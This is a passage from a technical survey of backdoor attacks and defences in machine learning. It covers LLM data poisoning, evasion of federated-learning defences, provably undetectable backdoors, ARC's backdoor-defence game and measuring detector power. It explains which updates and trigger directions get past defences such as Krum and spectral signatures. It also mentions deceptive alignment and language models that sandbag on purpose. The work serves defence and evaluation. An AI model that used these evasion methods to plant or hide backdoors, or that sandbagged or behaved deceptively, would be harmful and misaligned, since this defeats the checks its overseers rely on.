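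In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data, both for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German and for one that made a fine-tuned chatbot comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

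Methods that average over documents are less able to detect a fixed number of poisoned ones as the corpus grows, because a larger corpus dilutes them more. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest of these models trained on about 12 million documents and the largest on about 260 million. If each of the 250 poisoned documents scores 10σ too high, the average shifts by about 0.7 standard errors for the smallest model and 0.16 for the largest, both too small to detect.

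Spectral signatures would do no better on this corpus. Without class labels to divide the documents into smaller groups, the guarantee would require a gap of about 2,500σ between the clean and poisoned documents. Scoring documents one by one avoids the dilution but produces too many false alarms. Even if GradSentry worked as well on pretraining data as on its best dataset, it would flag about 156,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

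*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines why so few poisoned examples suffice, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared part, trained to separate two Gaussian clusters. When the squared part is switched off, the neuron can't learn a new feature, and the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as 1/√ε_c, where ε_c is the amount of poison. When the neuron can learn the squared feature, the required strength grows only as the fourth root of 1/ε_c. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and 3.2 times as strong in the second.

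Tran and colleagues found that spectral signatures work on learned activations but not on raw pixels, and the same formulas suggest why. If a clean classifier separates two classes with 93% accuracy and poison makes up 0.1% of the target class, the trigger has to move an input by about 10.6 standard deviations for the backdoor to succeed 90% of the time. This is far less than the 77 standard deviations that guarantee detection. But the neuron squares the trigger's component, and in the squared feature the poisoned examples are about 79 standard deviations from the clean ones. The 79 and the 77 both grow as 1/√ε_c, so in this model the learned feature exposes the poison however rare it becomes. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the poisoned examples are also much more spread out in the squared feature than the guarantee allows, and nobody has shown that a deep network amplifies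 a rare trigger as much.

The strength a trigger needs also depends on its direction. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, it is proportional to the data's standard deviation in that direction, so a trigger can be weaker where the data vary less, although they write the opposite. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) agree with the formula in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. For linear models with a squared loss, they prove that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where the data vary least, and they see the same pattern in a standard image network. This is a problem for spectral signatures, which rely on the direction where the data vary most. A trigger could be many times larger than the ordinary variation in its own direction and still add too little variance to make that direction the top one, unless the network's learned features amplify it.

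Flynn and colleagues also found that, for a fixed trigger at test time, the backdoor's success rate peaks at a certain trigger strength in the training data and declines beyond it. Very conspicuous poisoned examples are easy to classify, so their loss falls quickly and their gradients stop changing the model. A defender who ranks examples by loss gradient size late in training may therefore rank the most conspicuous poison low.

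A single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for both kinds of model, assuming the attacker knows the training method, the size of the training set and bounds on the data, but not the individual training examples. The theorem doesn't show that the attack would go unnoticed. For linear models, the proof requires a poisoned example whose length as a vector grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. Much shorter examples sufficed in experiments on real data, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether a defender could detect them.

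### When the server sees only updates

In federated learning, the server can inspect the participants' updates but not their training examples. In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested edge-case backdoors in this setting on five tasks.

| Task | Participants | Active per round | Rare inputs | Answer the attacker taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest planes | Truck |
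| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from Swedish church records | One |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | Words with negative associations |

The networks were small even for 2020, so the results are best read as history. They still show which assumptions a defence depends on.

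Wang and colleagues tried five defences on the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet tasks, with one attack every ten rounds. Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. Krum accepts only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum accepts several. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A few outliers can't move this point far. The fifth defence, a weak form of differential privacy, adds random noise to the combined model.

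Whether the backdoor got past the defences depended on how much the attacker controlled. An attacker who could change only the local data, and otherwise trained as instructed, got past norm clipping and RFA on CIFAR-10 but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. Training on mislabelled planes produced an unusually large update, which both rules rejected. On the tweets, this kind of attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. An attacker who controlled the update itself, and could keep it close to the shared model, got past all five defences. Krum strengthened this attack, because when it picked the attacker's update it discarded all the updates from honest clients in that round.

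Wang and colleagues found that attacking less often slowed the backdoor down, but even infrequent attackers succeeded if training went on long enough. In one series of experiments, attackers made up between 0.5% and 5% of the participants and acted only when the server selected them. At 0.5% of 200 participants, there is one attacker, whom the server selects about once in 20 rounds.

They also offer a theorem on how small a malicious change can be. Suppose that changing each of k edge-case inputs by at most δ would make the clean network give the attacker's answer. Then some change to the weights of one layer produces the same answers on the unaltered inputs, keeps the answers on all the ordinary examples, and has a size of at most

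δ√k/ρ.

ρ is the smallest singular value of the table of activations at that layer, with one row per example. If δ is small and ρ isn't, the backdoor needs only a small change, and a limit on the length of updates won't prevent it. But the theorem requires the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples. For CIFAR-10 that means more than 50,000 neurons in one layer. The theorem therefore explains how a small update could carry a backdoor in a very wide network, but it doesn't prove that such an update exists for the networks tested in the paper.

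### What screening costs honest participants

Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the data-only attack on CIFAR-10 because the attacker's update looked unusual, but an update from an honest participant with unusual data looks unusual too. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the images of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest participants, who labelled them correctly. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an honest one, but only when several of the ten honest participants were active in the same round. Since each round uses ten of the 200 participants, at least two of those ten are active together in only about 8% of rounds.

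Simple geometry explains both results. Suppose each update is the sum of a part that everyone shares and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts are perpendicular, as random vectors with millions of entries nearly are. The squared distance between two ordinary updates is then 2. If one participant also has some rare planes that add a component of length 0.3 in a new direction, the squared distance from its update to every ordinary one is 2 + 0.3², or 2.09.

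That small difference puts the plane holder farther away every time, because with a million independent entries the squared distances vary by chance by only about 0.003. Krum accepts only the closest update, so it never picks the plane holder's. If two honest plane holders are active together, their extra components cancel when the server compares their updates, so they are only 2 apart. This makes both look more ordinary, which fits the occasional acceptances by Multi-Krum.

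We can't tell from the distance what the participant taught the model. Training on planes labelled "airplane" and training on planes labelled "truck" can add components of the same length to an update, but in different directions, and Krum would reject both updates.

Wang and colleagues measured the consequences in a separate experiment with 90 participants, all active in every round. One honest participant had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline missing from CIFAR-10. For 50 rounds, an attacker sent updates trained on mislabelled pictures of Southwest planes. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected the honest participant's updates, and the final model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor.

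Wang and colleagues summarise such effects by dividing the lowest accuracy any participant gets on their own data by the highest. If the lowest is 45% and the highest is 90%, the ratio is 0.5. Krum lowered this ratio. Average accuracy alone wouldn't show the change, because one participant in 90 hardly affects the average.

Adding noise had a similar drawback. Enough noise weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell even more, because noise erases whatever the model has learned from few examples, whether it is right or wrong.

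### When participants' data differ

The geometry so far assumes that all the individual parts have the same length, but real participants differ much more. One phone may hold mainly photographs of dogs and another mainly cars, and some hold far more data than others. Suppose the squared lengths of the individual parts range from 0.8 to 1.2. The squared distance between two ordinary updates then ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, and the extra 0.09 from the rare planes is too small to stand out from that variation.

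This helps both honest plane holders and attackers, because Krum no longer rejects them every time. Krum also favours updates that stay close to the shared model. An update whose individual part has a squared length of 0.5, plus a malicious component of length 0.3, lies at a squared distance of about 1.59 from a typical honest update. Typical honest updates lie at a squared distance of 2 from each other, so Krum would favour the malicious one. This plausibly explains why Krum strengthened the attacks by participants who controlled their own updates.

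To keep false alarms low, a server has to set its detection threshold by how much honest participants' updates vary. The more their data differ, the larger a malicious component has to be to exceed the threshold. Detection rates measured on participants with similar data therefore can't be carried over to participants whose data vary. Wang and colleagues gave participants uneven mixtures of classes in the three image tasks, divided the tweets at random, and used real users' posts for Reddit. The tasks also differ in their networks and numbers of participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of uneven data. In the experiment with the WOW planes, the other participants had similar data, which makes a single unusual participant easiest to detect.

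Rejecting unusual participants can also remove a protection, because the backdoor weakens when honest participants hold correctly labelled edge cases. Wang and colleagues found that it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of these examples, and weaker when they held 90%. A server that uses Krum may therefore discard the updates that would have corrected the model. If an attacker's update gets past Krum in a later round, the server will have no updates from honest participants with these examples to undo it.

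## Limits on every test, and what changes when the trigger arrives

Some of the failures so far come from gradients themselves, but for some backdoors, no efficient test of the finished model works, even one that doesn't use gradients. The problem changes if the defender judges each input as it arrives, because then nobody has to find the trigger.

### Comparing two networks on every input

Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever differs from a reference function is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. An efficient method for all such puzzles would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check, and few researchers expect such a method to exist.

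The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For an input x, max(2x − 1, 0) measures how true the variable is, and max(1 − 2x, 0) how false. Each clause adds up the three measures it needs and caps the total at 1. If A is 0.9, B is 0.2 and C is 0.6, the clause "A or B or not C" scores 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8. With m clauses, the network computes

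f(x) = max(total score of all clauses − (m − 1), 0),

and the reference function g is zero everywhere.

If the puzzle has a solution, every clause scores 1 there, so f is 1 and differs from g. Conversely, suppose f is positive at some point. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 can't lower any clause's score, so f stays positive. Every clause now scores either 0 or 1, and the total exceeds m − 1 only if they all score 1, so this point is a solution. Anyone who could always tell efficiently whether f and g differ could therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. Wang and colleagues add that an earlier hardness proof for ReLU networks used the same idea.

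The trigger region contains only points that round to a solution, so with 100 variables and a single solution, p is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Solutions must be rare for the puzzle to be hard. If one assignment in a thousand worked, 3,000 random guesses would probably find one. But rarity alone doesn't make the puzzle hard. If the clauses state the value of each variable, there is only one solution and anyone can read it off.

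NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Programs for solving such puzzles routinely handle industrial ones with many thousands of variables by exploiting their structure. The proof doesn't show that a network trained on photographs resembles the hard puzzles. The question is also stricter than a defender needs, since two clean networks that differ on one borderline photograph would count as different.

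### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every randomly generated case, so a backdoor built on such a problem doesn't rely on worst-case hardness. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) introduced backdoors of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Two later papers extend the idea to deeper networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers image classifiers like those people download from public repositories, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks with a random first layer.

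In the two 2026 papers, a defender receives a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored and must decide which it is. The *advantage* of a test is its detection power minus its false alarm rate, so guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has 1. A backdoor counts as "undetectable" if the advantage of every permitted test shrinks to zero as the networks grow. The papers differ in which tests they permit and what they assume.

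| Backdoor | Models covered | Defender's access | Assumption | What the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with digital signatures | Classifiers in general | Inputs and outputs | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Efficiently finding any input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, hidden in the weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random weights | All weights | Sparse PCA, or a problem called continuous learning with errors, is hard | Efficiently telling backdoored models from honest ones |
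| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All weights and the data distribution | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficiently telling the backdoored model from the original with random noise added to some weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, and later layers that distort distances only to a limited degree | All weights | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the claim that outsiders can't exploit it | Telling backdoored models from honest ones with more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computing power |

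Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. If the extra variance is small enough, spectral signatures fail to detect it. A defender with unlimited time could try every set of coordinates, but there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 31 out of 1,000. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method does much better than guessing when the extra variance is this small.

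Choudhary and colleagues also tested their backdoor, and the trigger worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to a correct verdict 56% of the time.

However, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy reference model gives the same answers as the original, provided the original separates the classes clearly enough. If so, a defender who knows the original's accuracy can detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. For a model that should be 90% accurate, even the smallest drop, 1.5 points, is five standard errors on 10,000 test pictures. The theorem describes the limit of ever wider layers, so the drop in accuracy doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that networks of the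 tested size are still some way from that limit.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a different kind of backdoor, whose owner knows a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the network's output almost the same. The change to the input is large, unlike in ordinary adversarial examples, where a slight change to the input alters the output a lot. A face-matching system, for example, might treat two very different inputs as the same person.

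Every input has such a partner, so this backdoor isn't confined to a small trigger region. Honestly trained networks of this type contain these pairs too, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where they are. The difficulty here doesn't come from rarity, so making the trigger more common wouldn't help a defender.

The guarantee isn't absolute. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, a test's best possible advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 0.1, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a backdoor at most about 15% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, comes close to this limit. An attacker with the secret can produce pairs of inputs whose outputs are closer than anyone else can efficiently achieve, by a factor that grows roughly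 as 2^(n/m), which is about 10³⁰ in this example before smaller corrections.

A backdoor can also be undetectable even if it gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the secret provides.

The argument about a randomly placed trigger covered only searches that query the model, but the results for defenders with all the weights rule out efficient tests of any kind, including statistics of the weights. However, these results apply only to attackers who control the weights and design the backdoor around a computationally hard problem. Poisoned training data may well leave stronger traces, as the success of Microsoft's scanner suggests.

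### When the trigger is also a natural feature

The cryptographic results assume that everyone agrees on what a clean model is. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender who has only a training set may not be able to say what counts as a backdoor. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else, even though every altered training picture still showed a cat and had the correct label.

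Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose two identical training sets contain photos of cats in hats. In one set an attacker added the hats, while in the other people simply like photographing cats in hats. A detector that sees only the data must treat both sets the same way. Its detection rate on the first therefore equals its false alarm rate on the second, however much computing power it uses. To do better, the defender has to assume something about natural data or the attack.

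According to Khaddaj and colleagues, all existing methods make such assumptions. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separable from clean ones in the activations, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. Other methods assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, or that useful natural features each appear in more training examples than an attacker could poison. The last assumption is doubtful for real data, because many useful features appear in only a few examples.

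The Southwest backdoor is easier to find by inspection than the hat backdoor because its labels are wrong. A person looking at the poisoned pictures can spot planes that aren't labeled "airplane". Checking the labels would not reveal the hat backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it improves the model's output on other examples that contain it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker backdoor feature. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their practical method uses an approximation that needs less compute.

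This assumption sensibly ties detection to how well the attack works, but it may cause false alarms on rare natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where adding one more picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Their measure counts the breed as a strong feature, so a defender who deletes the examples with the strongest feature might delete the pictures of that breed.

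### A game in which the trigger arrives

The defender's position improves when the task is to judge a particular input. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu set out a game for this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In this report's notation, it goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and a clean function g from an agreed class. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
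2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f from the same class. It must differ from g at x*, and its trigger probability can be at most p.
3. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives g with a random input or f with the trigger x*.
4. The defender, who has the function's full description and can sample its answers on random inputs, accepts or rejects the input.

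The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ only at that input and treat either one as the clean function, and the defender couldn't tell which was backdoored.

The attacker must also choose g before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x* first could choose a g that returns 1 at x* and an f that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or g, the function would return 1 at a random input and, almost always, 0 on the input the defender was given, so the defender could only guess which one it was.

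### Voting among copies

With unlimited computing time, the defender can use a voting method. They sample the function's answers on random inputs, learn a new function from that sample alone, and compare the two functions' answers on the suspect input. They repeat this many times with fresh samples and reject the input if most of the learned functions disagree with the original. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this method as distillation plus ensembling.

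The method works because the trigger is rare, which is also what prevents a defender from finding it by sampling. With samples of about 1/(5p) inputs, at most one sample in five contains a triggered input. In the other samples, every answer matches g's, so copies learned from them tend to answer as g would, even at x*, where f answers differently.

How well the copies predict g depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3, because lines can separate the three corners of a triangle in every way, but no set of four points allows this. A larger d means a more flexible class, which takes more examples to learn.

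The best known general prediction rule errs with probability at most d/m when it learns from m − 1 examples. By Markov's inequality, most of the copies are then wrong on an ordinary input with probability at most 2d/m. On the trigger, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the samples contained a triggered input, or at least a quarter of the copies were wrong for other reasons. After r rounds, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of the former to exp(−r/200), and Markov's inequality limits that of the latter to 4d/m. Averaging over the coin toss gives a failure probability of about 3d/m when r is large. Since m is slightly more than 1/(5p), the defender wins with probability at least

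1 − 15dp.

No method can guarantee a success rate above 1 − (d − 1)p/2, unless that value is below one half, the rate achieved by guessing. So defence is reliable when p is much smaller than 1/d, but cannot be guaranteed when p is much larger than 1/d.

For d = 100 and p = 10⁻⁵, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. This takes about 1,400 rounds with a sample of 20,000 inputs in each, or about 28 million evaluations of the function. If the trigger is a hundred times as rare, the guaranteed win rate rises to 99.985%, but each sample must be a hundred times as large.

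The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks. ARC puts the VC dimension of a network near its number of parameters. With 10 million parameters, the formula beats guessing only if p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a trigger that appears once in 100,000 inputs is far too common for the guarantee to cover. ARC notes that networks usually learn much better than such bounds suggest, which would help the voting method.

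The guarantee is also weak for edge-case triggers, because it is an average over inputs x* that the game draws from the ordinary distribution. If one input in 100,000 shows a Southwest plane, a method can fail on every Southwest plane and still lose only 0.001 percentage points of average success. To catch that backdoor, the copies have to recognise Southwest planes as planes. They might, since they learn from the backdoored model's answers to ordinary photographs, which include other planes labelled correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

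ARC studies the game because it may parallel deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it notices signs that training is over. ARC doubts that voting would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of chance, and training new copies could produce the same behaviour again.

### When the defender has limited time

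The prediction rule behind the 1 − 15dp guarantee takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. In one of their examples, any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs. Defence is trivial because an attacker can't switch to a function that differs only on rare inputs, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class.

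For circuits of moderate size, which ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. The backdoored circuit differs from the clean one on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and an efficient defender who has the whole circuit and that input still can't do noticeably better than guessing. Because the trigger is so rare, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win using the voting method, but obfuscation makes detection infeasible in practice. A defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger, which suggests that records of how a model was trained could help.

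In the paper's decision tree example, a defender can sometimes do without learning. A decision tree tests bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly, each tree has at most s leaves, and the defender accepts a false alarm rate of δ. The defender rejects any input that lands in a leaf reached by at most a fraction δ/s of all inputs. There are at most s such leaves, so the defender rejects at most a fraction δ of ordinary inputs.

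The trigger x* reaches one leaf in f and one in g, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Because the bits are independent, the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, so this product can't exceed p. The trigger is random, so its leaf in g has a share above δ/s with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, if p is below δ²/s², its leaf in f has a share below δ/s, and the defender rejects it. For trees with 1,000 leaves and a false alarm rate of 1%, the defender rejects inputs whose leaf receives at most one input in 100,000, and the guarantee holds for p below 10⁻¹⁰.

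This method looks at how the tree reached its answer on the suspect input. Activation probes on language models use a similar idea, but a backdoor doesn't have to produce an unusual internal state. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula whose backdoored version differs from the clean one on a single input. On that input, each gate receives a combination of values that it also receives on at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who checks the gates one by one finds nothing unusual. An equivalent way of writing the formula contains a part that switches on for only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which would expose the trigger immediately.

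### What detection at run time still needs

A defender who judges inputs as they arrive doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, however many places it could be hidden. This can help even when nobody can find the backdoor in the weights. According to ARC, Goldwasser and colleagues have a defence that averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input. The defence works if the model is smooth enough.

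But the check has to run on every input before the model's answer takes effect. The defender also needs a standard for what is normal and a low false alarm rate. If one photo in 100,000 shows a Southwest plane and the check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photos, a million photos will produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, offer a guarantee on false alarms that holds for any model. The defender gives each of n clean inputs a score for how suspicious it looks, and sets the alarm threshold so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

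1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here α is the highest false alarm rate the defender will accept, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The square root term accounts for the limited number of clean inputs. With 1,000 clean inputs, the paper's default, and δ = 5%, this term is 0.043, so the theorem can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 4.3%. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would take about 1.8 million clean inputs.

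When the defender wants a rate below this limit, the method sets the threshold at the highest clean score. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the 3/N rule does. If the highest score comes from a set of 1,000 clean inputs, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 1,000 new clean inputs will exceed it. A million photos would then produce at most about 3,000 false alarms, which a few people could review.

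In practice, Xian and colleagues score an input by how far its activations are from the average activations of clean inputs, adjusting for how much the activations vary in each direction. They estimate the average and the variation from the same clean inputs they use to set the threshold. This makes those inputs look slightly more typical than new clean inputs, so a careful defender would use separate sets of clean inputs for the two steps.

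The guarantee does not cover detection power. Xian and colleagues state that proving anything about it requires assumptions about the triggered inputs, for much the same reason that Khaddaj and colleagues give for training data. In tests against ten image attacks, the method's AUC was between 0.92 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.71 and 0.99 on traffic signs. STRIP, an older method that blends each input with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes, scored between 0.39 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

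None of the ten attacks used natural rare inputs. A Southwest plane might have unusual activations and set off the alarm, but so might a plane from any other airline missing from the clean set, even if the model labels it correctly. A service that blocked every flagged photo would therefore turn away some honest users, much as Krum rejected the participant with WOW planes. Comparing the model's answers with freshly trained copies' answers could distinguish the two cases, because the copies should disagree with the model about the Southwest plane and agree with it about the others.

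## What a search that finds nothing is worth

A search that finds no backdoor should lower the defender's belief that the model has one. By Bayes's rule, the size of the change depends on the search's detection power and its false alarm rate:

odds after = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false alarm rate).

Suppose 5% of models like the suspect model have a backdoor, and a search detects 60% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 such models, 500 are backdoored and the search misses 200 of them. It also clears 9,025 of the 9,500 clean models. A model that passes therefore has a backdoor with probability 200/9,225, or about 2.2%. If every backdoor has a rare trigger and the search detects only 5% of those, it misses 475, and the probability is 475/9,500, or 5%, the same as before the search.

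In practice the 5% covers several kinds of backdoor. If 400 of the 500 use patches and 100 use rare natural triggers, a search that finds 60% of the first kind and 5% of the second misses 160 with patches and 95 with rare natural triggers. When the search finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from 5% to 2.7%, but the probability of one with a rare natural trigger stays at about 1%, and would stay there even if the search found every patch.

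Repeating the search may not help either. If each run has an independent 60% chance of finding any backdoor, five clean runs lower the probability that the model has one from 5% to 0.07%. If every run misses the same 40% of backdoors and flags the same clean models, five clean runs lower it only to 2.2%. A power test should therefore include several runs on the same model.

### Measuring power with planted backdoors

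A defender can measure a search's power by planting known test backdoors in copies of the model and searching for them. The test backdoors should vary in trigger type, trigger probability and sharpness, meaning how quickly the backdoor stops working as the trigger is distorted. Trigger probability and sharpness need to vary separately, because a patch that never occurs naturally can be easy to find, while a three-token name that occurs more often can be nearly impossible to find. Three settings of each property give 27 kinds of backdoor, so testing 20 models of each kind takes 540 models. Even 20 models per kind give only a rough estimate of power. If a search finds the backdoor in 12 of the 20, its measured power is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

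*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) used 288 models, made up of clean models and 18 backdoored models for each combination of attack, dataset and network. Each backdoored model had a randomly chosen trigger pattern, size and position, and a random fraction of poisoned training data. The study excluded backdoored models that did badly on ordinary pictures or still detected many objects in triggered ones. This avoids counting failed backdoors as misses, but it means the measured detection power applies only to backdoors that almost always work.

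Backdoors planted to test a search often don't work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models from AuditBench, a suite of language models with planted hidden behaviours. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and if that rate was more than 20 percentage points above an unmodified model's after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. If a search found exactly those seven behaviours, its power against working ones would be 100%, but a defender who counted all 13 would estimate it at 54%.

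Test backdoors can also be too easy to find. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that models which freely confess their hidden behaviour are poor substitutes for models that conceal it, so it includes models that vary in how strongly they resist confessing.

To measure how closely an input must match a text trigger to activate the backdoor, a defender can try similar phrases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests 42 phrases in ten categories, including the exact trigger and versions with different numbers or verbs. The researchers expected the backdoor to respond to any citation of the same general form, but it responded to a narrower set.

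Measured power also depends on how close the search inputs come to the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that set it off scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that did not set it off scored only 3.7 above. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter, but much less so for a rare name.

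The person running the search shouldn't know which models are backdoored. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a blind test in which one team had to identify which of ten language models were underperforming on purpose. The team could take the test blind only once, so the researchers couldn't estimate detection rates. Several techniques looked promising after the team learned the answers, but the researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that they would have worked blind. The choice of models can also leak information. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor was blind, but the researchers had used the true hidden trait to choose which version of some models to show it.

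The defender should report power for each kind of backdoor separately. An average of 60% could mean 95% for one kind and 25% for another, and an attacker who knows the search would choose the second kind.

### False alarms and thresholds

To measure false alarms, the defender needs clean models that resemble the suspect model. Copies of the suspect model are unsuitable because they may contain a backdoor. For each configuration they tested, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same examples, minus the poisoned ones. Such controls show whether a detector is responding to the backdoor or only to the extra training.

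The defender should set the alarm threshold on one group of clean models and measure false alarms on another. If none of 20 clean models sets off the alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. By the 3/N rule, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. It is difficult to find that many clean large language models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* notes that most of the earlier detectors it surveys need known clean models, and often known backdoored ones, to choose their settings.

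False alarms make a clean result less informative. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the blind auditor looked for hidden traits in an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It correctly concluded that the model had none in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. If a backdoor search detected 60% of backdoors but also raised false alarms on 50% of models without one, a clean result would lower a 5% prior probability of a backdoor only to 4%.

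In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) used 14 clean and 14 backdoored models to choose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is power minus the false alarm rate. Cryptographers call this quantity the advantage. When J is 0, a clean result leaves the defender's belief unchanged. Maximising J gives a 1-point loss of power the same weight as a 1-point rise in false alarms, so a defender who worries more about missing a backdoor should give power more weight.

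### What a certified detector guarantees

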